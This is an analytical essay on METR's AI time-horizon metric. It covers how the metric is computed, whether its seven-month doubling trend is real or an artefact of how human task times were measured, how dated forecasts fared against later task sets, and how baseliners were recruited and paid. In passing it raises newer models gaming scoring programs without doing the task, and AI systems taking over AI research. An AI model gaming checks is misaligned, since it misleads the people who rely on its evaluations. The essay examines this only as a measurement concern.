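# Is the doubling of AI time horizons a stable trend or an artefact of measurement?

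## What a time horizon is, and what would make its doubling an artefact

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by task length, meaning the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. A system's 50% time horizon, usually just called its time horizon, is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has an estimated time horizon of 4 minutes, roughly the time a person needs to look up a fact on the web (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

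The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's tasks are mostly about software. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein said this is partly because the organisation worries most about AI systems taking over AI research and so speeding up their own development. His other reasons were that AI developers concentrate on software and that a program can check the answers.

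METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ordinary benchmarks could not have shown this, because models go from near zero to the top score within a few years, and the harder benchmark that researchers write next has no common scale with the old one. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts every model from GPT-2 onwards on the same scale. METR has kept measuring since, but its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes the capabilities of current models as increasingly hard to measure.

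### From tasks to a trend line

METR's first task set, TH1.0, contained 170 tasks, each with written instructions and a scoring program. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from a collection called HCAST and take people from about a minute to about 30 hours. In one of these, people took 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, which METR rated at eight hours each.

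To set the human times, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at most of the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For the 21 HCAST tasks with no usable successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time.

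Each AI model then attempted each of the same tasks about eight times. A model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a command line and runs it step by step. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where the scoring program returns a graded score, METR sets the passing threshold at human performance, so partial progress on a hard problem usually counts as a fail.

At this point there is a success rate for each model on each task, and a human time for each task. METR fits a curve through them, the success curve:

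p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the task's human time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β is the model's slope, which sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is its 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

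For each model, fitting finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. According to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen close variants of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's definition is more general because it does not assume a logistic curve. For any probability q, the horizon is the human completion time at which a model's success rate, averaged over some population of tasks, crosses q. The horizon therefore depends on the population of tasks as well as the model, and a different sample of tasks, or a different curve fitted to the same data, will give a different number.

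The trend line is a second, separate fit. Kwa and colleagues took the models that were at or near the frontier when released and fitted a least-squares straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date, ln h = a + b × date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. They got 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, calculated from 10,000 random resamplings of the task families, tasks and attempts. The horizons themselves are estimated without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a straight line. At this rate, horizons double about ten times in six years, growing by a factor of roughly 1,300.

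### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR's first published figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as relayed by the LessWrong user tdko. The 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and in a logistic curve the logarithm of the odds equals β(ln h − ln t). So ln 4 = β × ln(137/25), with both times in minutes, which gives β = 1.386/1.701, or about 0.81. METR writes the same relation as 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β). By this curve, GPT-5 should succeed about 86% of the time on 15-minute tasks, 66% on one-hour tasks and roughly one time in four on eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds by about 1.75.

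The slope is gentle, since cutting a task to less than a fifth of its length only raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. The formula gives a 99% horizon of under half a minute, but that figure shouldn't be trusted. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, estimated in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

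The uncertainty is large even for the 50% horizon, where GPT-5's 95% interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours. For the 80% horizon, it ran from 8 to 65 minutes. METR has since re-estimated many models on TH1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and reported that the new values mostly fell inside the old intervals (METR, 2026).

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of around two hours might have an even chance on each task, or it might always solve half of them and always fail the rest. GPT-5 fell between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current estimates, reports that GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

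### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an AI system can run on its own. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR does not report their running times, which vary with the provider and the setup. In the discussion under tdko's post, one commenter compared Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work continuously for 30 hours with METR's horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes for the same model, and asked what the 30 hours could then mean. The two figures don't conflict, because a system can run for 30 hours on a task that a person would finish in two.

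METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much of a real job consists of dealing with other people and working out what needs doing. The horizon therefore doesn't measure what share of jobs, or of a working day, AI can do. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do everything an employee does in a day. The baseliners had no prior context for each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa's note puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

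Work counts as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that all work shorter than two hours can be handed over to an AI. Kwa notes that where a mistake is serious and hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at success rates of 98% or more.

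### Four claims under one chart

People who cite METR's chart may be relying on any of four claims, and the evidence for them differs.

- The level of the horizon: how long it is for a given model. In March 2025 the leader was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes.
- The growth rate: how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues' answer was 212 days.
- The acceleration: whether the doubling time has itself become shorter. Using only models from 2024, the same paper found 104 days, a gap from the long-run trend that its authors called difficult to distinguish from noise. Rein's guess in September 2025, offered with very low confidence, was that a four-month doubling had replaced the seven-month one.
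- The transfer to real work: whether a system with a given horizon can do work of that length outside the test.

A criticism can undermine one of these claims without affecting another. If the baseliners were all three times slower than the people who normally do such work, every horizon is three times too long, but the growth rate is unaffected. If the tasks are much tidier than real ones, both the level and the growth rate may be right for the test but a poor guide to office work. Forecasts also depend more on some of the claims than on others. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That date depends heavily on the growth rate and hardly at all on the exact level in 2025, and it has practical meaning only if the results transfer to real work. Kwa's later note likewise treats the slope of the long-run trend,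 rather than the horizon of any particular model, as the useful number.

### Which errors can change a doubling time

T is the true time a task takes a human, and t is the recorded time. H is a model's true time horizon, and h is the measured one.

Suppose every recorded time is too long by the same factor c, so that t = cT. The models still pass and fail the same tasks, so the fitted horizon is also too long by a factor of c. On the log scale, ln h = ln H + ln c. The trend line moves up by ln c but keeps its slope, so the doubling time does not change.

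Several real disputes are close to this kind. Kwa estimates that averaging the baseliners' times with the arithmetic mean would lengthen them by about 25%. The choice of humans matters far more. On a handful of METR's programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Even so, an error of this sort adds only a fixed delay to a forecast. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take a little under two years at 212 days each. METR's short summary of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, also gives a figure of around two years.

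Now let the error grow with task length. A convenient form is t = c × T^(1+γ), where γ (gamma) is zero if there is no such distortion. With γ = 0.2, a task that is truly ten times as long as another goes into the records as about sixteen times as long. A model's horizon is a point on the same axis, so it undergoes the same stretching:

ln h = ln c + (1 + γ) ln H

The constant c again only shifts the line. But the slope is now 1 + γ times too steep, and the doubling time, which is ln 2 over the slope, is too short by the same factor. Hence

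true doubling time = (1 + γ) × measured doubling time

If METR measures a doubling time of 130 days and γ is 0.2, the true doubling time is 156 days. If γ is −0.2, because the records understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones, the true doubling time is 104 days and progress is faster than the measurement suggests.

The size of γ depends on the range of task lengths over which the error builds up. TH1.0 spans a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time. If the longest tasks are overestimated twofold relative to the shortest, and the error accumulates evenly in between, γ is only about 0.08, and a measured doubling time of 212 days becomes 229. This is why Kwa could write that even an error correlated with task length would not affect the long-run doubling time much. If the same twofold error builds up between one-hour and sixteen-hour tasks, where the models of a single recent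 year or two might lie, γ is a third, and a measured doubling time of 130 days becomes 173.

The claim of acceleration is vulnerable for a related reason. A γ that changes with task length could create an apparent acceleration, whereas a constant γ would shorten old and new doubling times in the same proportion. If the true doubling time had been 212 days throughout, and human times were accurate up to an hour but had a γ of 0.5 beyond it, the measured doubling time would drop to 141 days once the best models passed the one-hour mark. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noticing that METR's data could have this problem. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration of 2025.

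A length-dependent error has plausibly occurred in at least one case. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Leaving out those hours shortens the estimates for short, easy tasks by a larger percentage than those for long ones, so the weaker models' horizons come out too low and the trend too steep. To explain the whole gap this way, γ would have to be about 0.5, which is large, and they present this only as the likely explanation. The example also shows that an error counts as constant here only if it changes every task's time by the same percentage, rather than by the same number of minutes.

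ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested both kinds of disturbance on METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between baseliners changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. If it did, the long tasks would look too short (a negative γ), and the measured growth would be too slow.

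Errors can also grow with a model's release date, whatever the length of the task. Newer models may have met more of the test tasks in their training, or may be better at satisfying the scoring program without doing the job. If such effects inflate the horizon by a factor that itself doubles every so many days, the growth rates add:

1/(measured doubling time) = 1/(true doubling time) + 1/(doubling time of the inflation)

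If measured time horizons were inflated by a factor that doubled every two years, a true doubling time of 158 days would be measured as 130 days. Timing humans more carefully would not reveal the inflation, and ErnestScribbler's check could not have detected it because it varied only the human times.

The two formulas also limit how much of the trend could be an artefact. A length-dependent error of the form above multiplies any real growth, so it cannot make a constant horizon appear to grow. An error tied to release dates could in principle do so, but to account for the whole rise between 2019 and 2025, it would have had to inflate the newest models' horizons about 1,300 times more than GPT-2's.

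## Repeated measurements and forecasts checked against them

METR has measured the trend with three task sets. Its first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was 212 days. METR kept testing more models on the same 170 tasks until November 2025, and by then its estimate for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223). METR rounds both figures to seven months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the second set, TH1.1, in January 2026. METR dropped 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals around the estimates. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with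 an interval of 170 to 729.

METR re-ran 14 of its 33 models. It did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new trend line uses their earlier TH1.0 values. Over the whole period, the time horizon in this combined series again doubled every 196 days. For models since 2023, where METR had both old and new measurements, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

The line became steeper because its two ends moved in opposite directions. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the one for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for little of the difference. It attributes the shift to the new tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Relative to TH1.0, the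 new set stretches the scale as much as a γ of about 0.26 would (165/131 = 1.26).

The new figure of 131 days lies only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but here 155 of the 170 old tasks remained, many of them unchanged.

### The ceiling, and TH2

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is twelve times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

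To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's task set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the results fit a horizon of 15 hours nearly as well as one of 50. The model was close to the set's ceiling, the range near its longest tasks where strong models solve almost everything and estimates become unreliable.

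Recent growth is almost impossible to measure near the ceiling. The central estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of about two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to allow anything from no growth to a doubling every three weeks.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks. It had no horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so data on the strongest models was becoming sparser as they approached the 16-hour limit. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, and it publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

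Kinniment and colleagues made longer horizons measurable in November 2026 with TH2, whose longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours by METR's estimate. On TH2 the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week. Faisal also notes that models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

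### One rate or an acceleration

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the trend line's start date. The table below gives estimates in days, with 95% intervals where available. The last row comes from a personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, which attributes the first two figures in that row to METR and gives the third as its own estimate.

| Measurements | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
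|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, models to November 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| TH1.1, after the update of 20 February 2026 | 183 | 123 (100–149) | 100 |

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from a period of slow growth between March 2023 and May 2024. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which is half a doubling in fourteen months. Over the next eighteen months, the best horizon rose from 5 minutes to 320, or six doublings of about 93 days each. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes the slow period, which a line that starts in 2024 mostly misses. The 89-day doubling time describes 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but a line that starts at the end of a plateau will be steep, so its slope alone is no reason to expect growth to continue at that rate.

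Estimates from shorter windows are less reliable. The same blog gets a doubling time of 45.5 days for the six months before its update. Estimates for the same year can also differ widely. Kwa and colleagues got 104 days from models released in 2024, whereas *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Growth in 2024 was therefore unusually fast by Kwa and colleagues' estimate but close to the historical rate by ryan_greenblatt's.

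The choice of models also affects the trend. Fitting the line only to frontier models makes sense for a question about the best systems, but a model can reach the frontier partly because its time horizon was overestimated by chance. When all measurements are about equally noisy, this raises the whole line without changing its slope. Measurements get noisier near the ceiling of the task suite, so recent models are overestimated more and the line is somewhat too steep. The effect is limited because the models are tested on shared tasks and so have much of their measurement error in common.

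A single seven-month doubling time no longer fits METR's measurements for recent years. On TH1.0, it was hard to tell whether growth had sped up, because the long-run doubling time of 196 days was well inside the interval for models since 2023. On TH1.1, the long-run figure is outside that interval, and TH2's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months also excludes seven months.

Two things slightly weaken the case for a speed-up. First, the stitched series combines new, lower values for GPT-4 with old values for its predecessors, which flattens the line just before 2023 and sharpens the bend. METR might have removed some of that bend by re-running GPT-3.5. Re-running GPT-2 would probably not have changed its value much, since the tasks METR added all came from HCAST, whose tasks take people a minute or more, and GPT-2's horizon is only seconds. Second, as Cunningham noticed, systematic errors in the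 estimated times of long tasks could produce a bend of this kind. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics.

It is harder to tell whether growth sped up again during 2026, because TH2's interval includes both TH1.1's rate since 2023 (4.3 months per doubling) and a rate twice as fast (about 2.2 months).

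### Which growth curves the data can rule out

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. METR compared exponential growth with linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and with hyperbolic growth, in which it rises so steeply that it becomes infinite on a particular date. For models from early 2019 to March 2025, METR found that the exponential fitted much better than either.

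METR also judged a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, to be a poor fit. It had seen no slowing, and the early part of such a curve says very little about where the top is. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 frontier models:

h = L × σ(a + b × date)

Here L is the level at which growth stops. They found that the curve passed its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is greatest, on 6 June 2025. They say Kwa and colleagues' logistic fit had put that point far in the future. The new curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

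That comparison favours the logistic curve. The curve has three parameters where the exponential has two, and the paper fits it to the horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. The paper acknowledges that the two fits aren't directly comparable. An error of 14 minutes is a tenth of GPT-5's horizon but more than twice GPT-4's, so a fit in minutes depends mostly on the newest models and very little on the first five years of data.

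The curve also implies a maximum horizon, which two of METR's measurements exceed. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In mid-2025 the best horizons were between an hour and a half and two hours, so this curve would level off between three and four hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4.8 hours on TH1.0 for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval is 5.3 hours.

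Ge and colleagues used the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make one, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. They also have another model, in which the horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning. Reasoning here means training models to work through a problem in text before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The base ability and the boost each follow their own S-curve. As one curve levels off, another can take over, so a series of breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential, but the growth will end if the breakthroughs stop.

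To support this, they prove a result about a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, each curve contributes a slope of 1 at first and a slope near 0 once it is well past its inflection. The total slope therefore starts near k and can only fall. Taken alone, the theorem implies that the doubling time gradually lengthens, whereas METR measured it shortening. The fitted version avoids this because reasoning begins to contribute partway through and raises the growth rate again.

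It dates the inflection in base ability to November 2024 and the one in reasoning to June 2026. TH2 came five months after the second date and showed no slowing. This is only mild evidence against the model, because a doubling time fitted over many months takes time to reflect a recent slowdown.

METR's comparison leaves open the possibility that the horizon is growing slightly faster than exponentially. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss modelled the growth of ability as linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating, and all four models fitted equally well. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, and quadratic growth in ability to faster than exponential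 growth.

The linear and quadratic paths gave widely different forecasts for when the horizon reaches 125 years. The 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear path and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic path. Moss's result is compatible with METR's, because METR ruled out a steady gain in minutes and one steep hyperbola, while the paths that Moss could not tell apart are all fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over the years with data.

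One theoretical argument is that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. If an AI system could eventually do any intellectual task that people can do, however long, its time horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. METR calls this a good argument, but adds that forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how growth speeds up, and that there is little data on this. The argument gives no date for the change, so it is compatible with exponential growth continuing for years.

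### Forecasts and their results

A dated forecast is a harder test of a trend than a fit to past data, because some curve can always be fitted to past data. The dates of several such forecasts have now passed.

The simplest are the extrapolations of March 2025. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February of that year, the two doubling times in Kwa and colleagues' paper give the following horizons:

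| Date | At 212 days | At 104 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.8 hours on TH1.0, 5.3 on TH1.1 |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.0 hours | 9.9 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| November 2026 (TH2) | 7.8 hours | 67 hours | about a working week |

Forecasts using the long-run rate were too low on every date. Forecasts using the rate from 2024 alone were closer. The last of these was too high, though by less than the table suggests, because GPT-6 Astra came out some time before METR published TH2. An increase from 59 minutes to 40 hours is 5.3 doublings, or one roughly every 119 days, if horizons measured on different task sets are comparable.

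Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, which now looks too late. At TH2's central rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to one working month around June 2027.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated progress. Its chart showed a curve on which each doubling took less time than the last and the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5's 80% horizon was measured at 25 minutes in August 2025, tdko called this strong evidence against the curve. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central path, but agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*.

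The gap had not closed by the end of the year, so the first forecast checked against the curve as drawn was wrong. A comment on Moss's post gives METR's 80% horizon for what was apparently Opus 4.5 as 42 minutes, about two and a half doublings short of four hours.

That does not refute the whole scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and puts the speed-up at around twofold, several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If both comparisons are right, research sped up with shorter horizons than the scenario required.

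Other people expected growth to slow. One commenter under tdko's post predicted that models would fall behind even the slower, seven-month line before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but conceded that a single new result might prove this wrong. The result for Opus 4.6 did so, because the slower line stood at about three hours when the model arrived, well below the bottom of its interval. tdko had also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of 2025, but by November Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon on TH1.0.

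ryan_greenblatt also thought much faster growth was possible. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that this might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The highest central estimate did not pass eight hours until about six months later.

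Expert forecasts can go out of date quickly, as Cotra's did in early 2026. On 14 January the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra reasoned that a little under two doublings a year would bring this to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, half the median forecast for December, with ten months still to go. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

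With the year nearly over, METR's best published figure is about a working week. That is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well under half of the revised guess from March. In January Cotra gave too little weight to the recent acceleration, and in March probably too much to a single measurement near the ceiling. TH2 uses different tasks from those Cotra had in mind, so neither comparison is exact.

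### Why a correct forecast cannot rule out a shared error

A successful extrapolation is evidence that the trend is real, though not proof. A line fitted to noise, or to a few conveniently chosen models, would be unlikely to predict how later models perform. Because fast growth continued through 2026, the acceleration in 2024 is hard to dismiss as chance.

But METR used the same kind of measurement to make the forecast and to check it. The measured horizon is h = B × H, where H is the true horizon and B is the factor by which the method inflates it. Checking an extrapolation of h against a new value of h tests only whether B × H kept growing at the same rate. In the earlier example, where steady growth in B turned a true doubling time of 158 days into a measured 130, a forecaster who used 130 days would predict h correctly every year.

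New task sets help test the trend only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the old sets. TH1.1 kept most of TH1.0's tasks, so its agreement on the long-run rate is a limited replication. TH2 reaches far beyond both, but the same organisation built it on the same idea of human time.

A better check would be a measure that does not share METR's method, ideally one that follows the same models over several months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a comparison of this sort using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons that Naam derives from the models' general benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also reports that the gap is widening. This could happen if the inflation grows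 with release date, or if the difference between tidy and messy tasks is growing.

### What drives the growth, and what could end it

A real trend can still stop when its cause does. According to Kwa and colleagues, AI agents often struggle more with carrying out long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. A toy calculation shows how reducing this weakness could produce exponential growth. If a model has a small probability e of making a fatal error at each step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without one. Halving the error rate doubles that length. If developers cut the error rate by the same percentage each month, the horizon would therefore grow exponentially.

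The cause of the falling error rate is disputed, but the main candidates are more computing power for training and better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites 2025 work by Whitfill and colleagues that splits horizon growth between computing power and software. They found that training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons had grown at about the same rate. A seven-month doubling time is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year, which is within that range.

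The match doesn't settle how much compute contributed. Compute and algorithms have both improved fairly steadily, so the match is consistent with any split between their contributions. To separate their effects, researchers need models from the same period that differ in compute, or a period in which one input changed pace and the other didn't. The split is also partly artificial, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A slowdown in spending on chips could therefore slow both.

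The faster recent rate is harder to explain by growth in compute alone. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold a year. If compute still grows three- to fourfold a year, and each doubling of compute doubles the horizon, then compute accounts for only about half to three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest must have another cause.

Reinforcement learning is one possible cause of the faster growth. Companies began to use it on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, and it works best where a program can check the answer, as in METR's tasks. Epoch AI makes the same point about the programming and mathematics tests on which it found a speed-up. If this is the cause, growth should eventually slow. A company can quickly raise reinforcement learning from a small share of its training compute to a large one only once. After that, compute for reinforcement learning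 can grow no faster than total training compute. Any growth that comes from spending more on each attempt should also slow, since costs per task cannot outpace budgets forever. TH2 was the first real test of this argument, and the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. However, the argument does not imply a particular date, and a slowdown in 2027 would still be compatible with it.

The other candidate, AI doing AI research, would have the opposite effect, because better models would help build their successors sooner and the doubling time could keep shrinking. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up.

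Tadepalli asks when such a loop could sustain itself without any more chips or researchers. In this model, AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per unit of computing power. Without the efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips would be spread over more and more tasks. The growing share is needed too, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise limit the pace of research.

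Tadepalli estimates a return for each side, which has to be above 1 for the loop to accelerate. The return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The loop took off in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli could trace came from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The capability figure uses METR's horizon trend as an input, so it is not independent evidence for that trend.

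These causes imply different future growth rates. Growth that depends on chip purchases should slow when spending on chips slows. Growth from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning should fall back towards the older rate, while growth from AI-assisted research could speed up further.

Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation of TH2 reaches 200 hours in July 2027, so the forecast can be checked then. Growing from 40 hours, one working week, to 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at the central rate. If the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, the horizon in July 2027 would be about 90 hours.

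It may be difficult to distinguish 90 hours from 200, since they differ by a factor of 2.2 and Opus 4.6's interval near the TH1.1 ceiling spanned a factor of twelve. TH2's longest tasks also take only 200 hours. TH1.0's longest took about 30 hours, and METR stopped trusting readings on TH1.1 at 16 hours. If TH2 becomes unreliable at a similar fraction of its range, it will do so at around 100 hours, which the best models would reach in about April 2027 at the current rate. METR will need longer tasks before then for the July figure to be very informative.

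## How the human times were obtained

To extend its scale to longer tasks, METR has to find out how long those tasks take people, which is slow and expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports more than 800 timed attempts by baseliners for TH1.0, totalling 2,529 hours. About 250 of the attempts were at single-step tasks that take seconds, so almost all the hours went into the other 558 attempts, which were at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Baseliners succeeded in 286 of those 558 (51%), and METR calculated the human times from the successful attempts only.

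### Recruitment and pay

The baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers this group far too small and unrepresentative to stand for software engineers in general, let alone humans. Across all of HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin calculates that a typical task in TH1.0 had around three successful attempts, and presumes the hard ones had fewer.

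The objection is sound for the level of the horizon, because a two-hour horizon means two hours for people like these. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He argues that any choice of reference group is a judgement call and that the important thing was to be consistent. Consistency protects the growth rate, provided a different group would be faster by the same percentage on short and long tasks.

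Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. METR gave anyone who succeeded a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on the task. A second bonus, for the fastest person, was their full rate multiplied by that average.

Suppose the average time is four hours and the rate is $80 an hour. Success then brings a bonus of $160, and being the fastest brings another $320. A baseliner earns more on average by taking an extra hour unless it lowers their chance of being the fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Someone already well behind loses nothing by slowing down. Witkin's conclusion that the average baseliner had a financial reason to go slower is correct on these terms, although the gain is smaller for anyone who could have spent the hour on other paid work.

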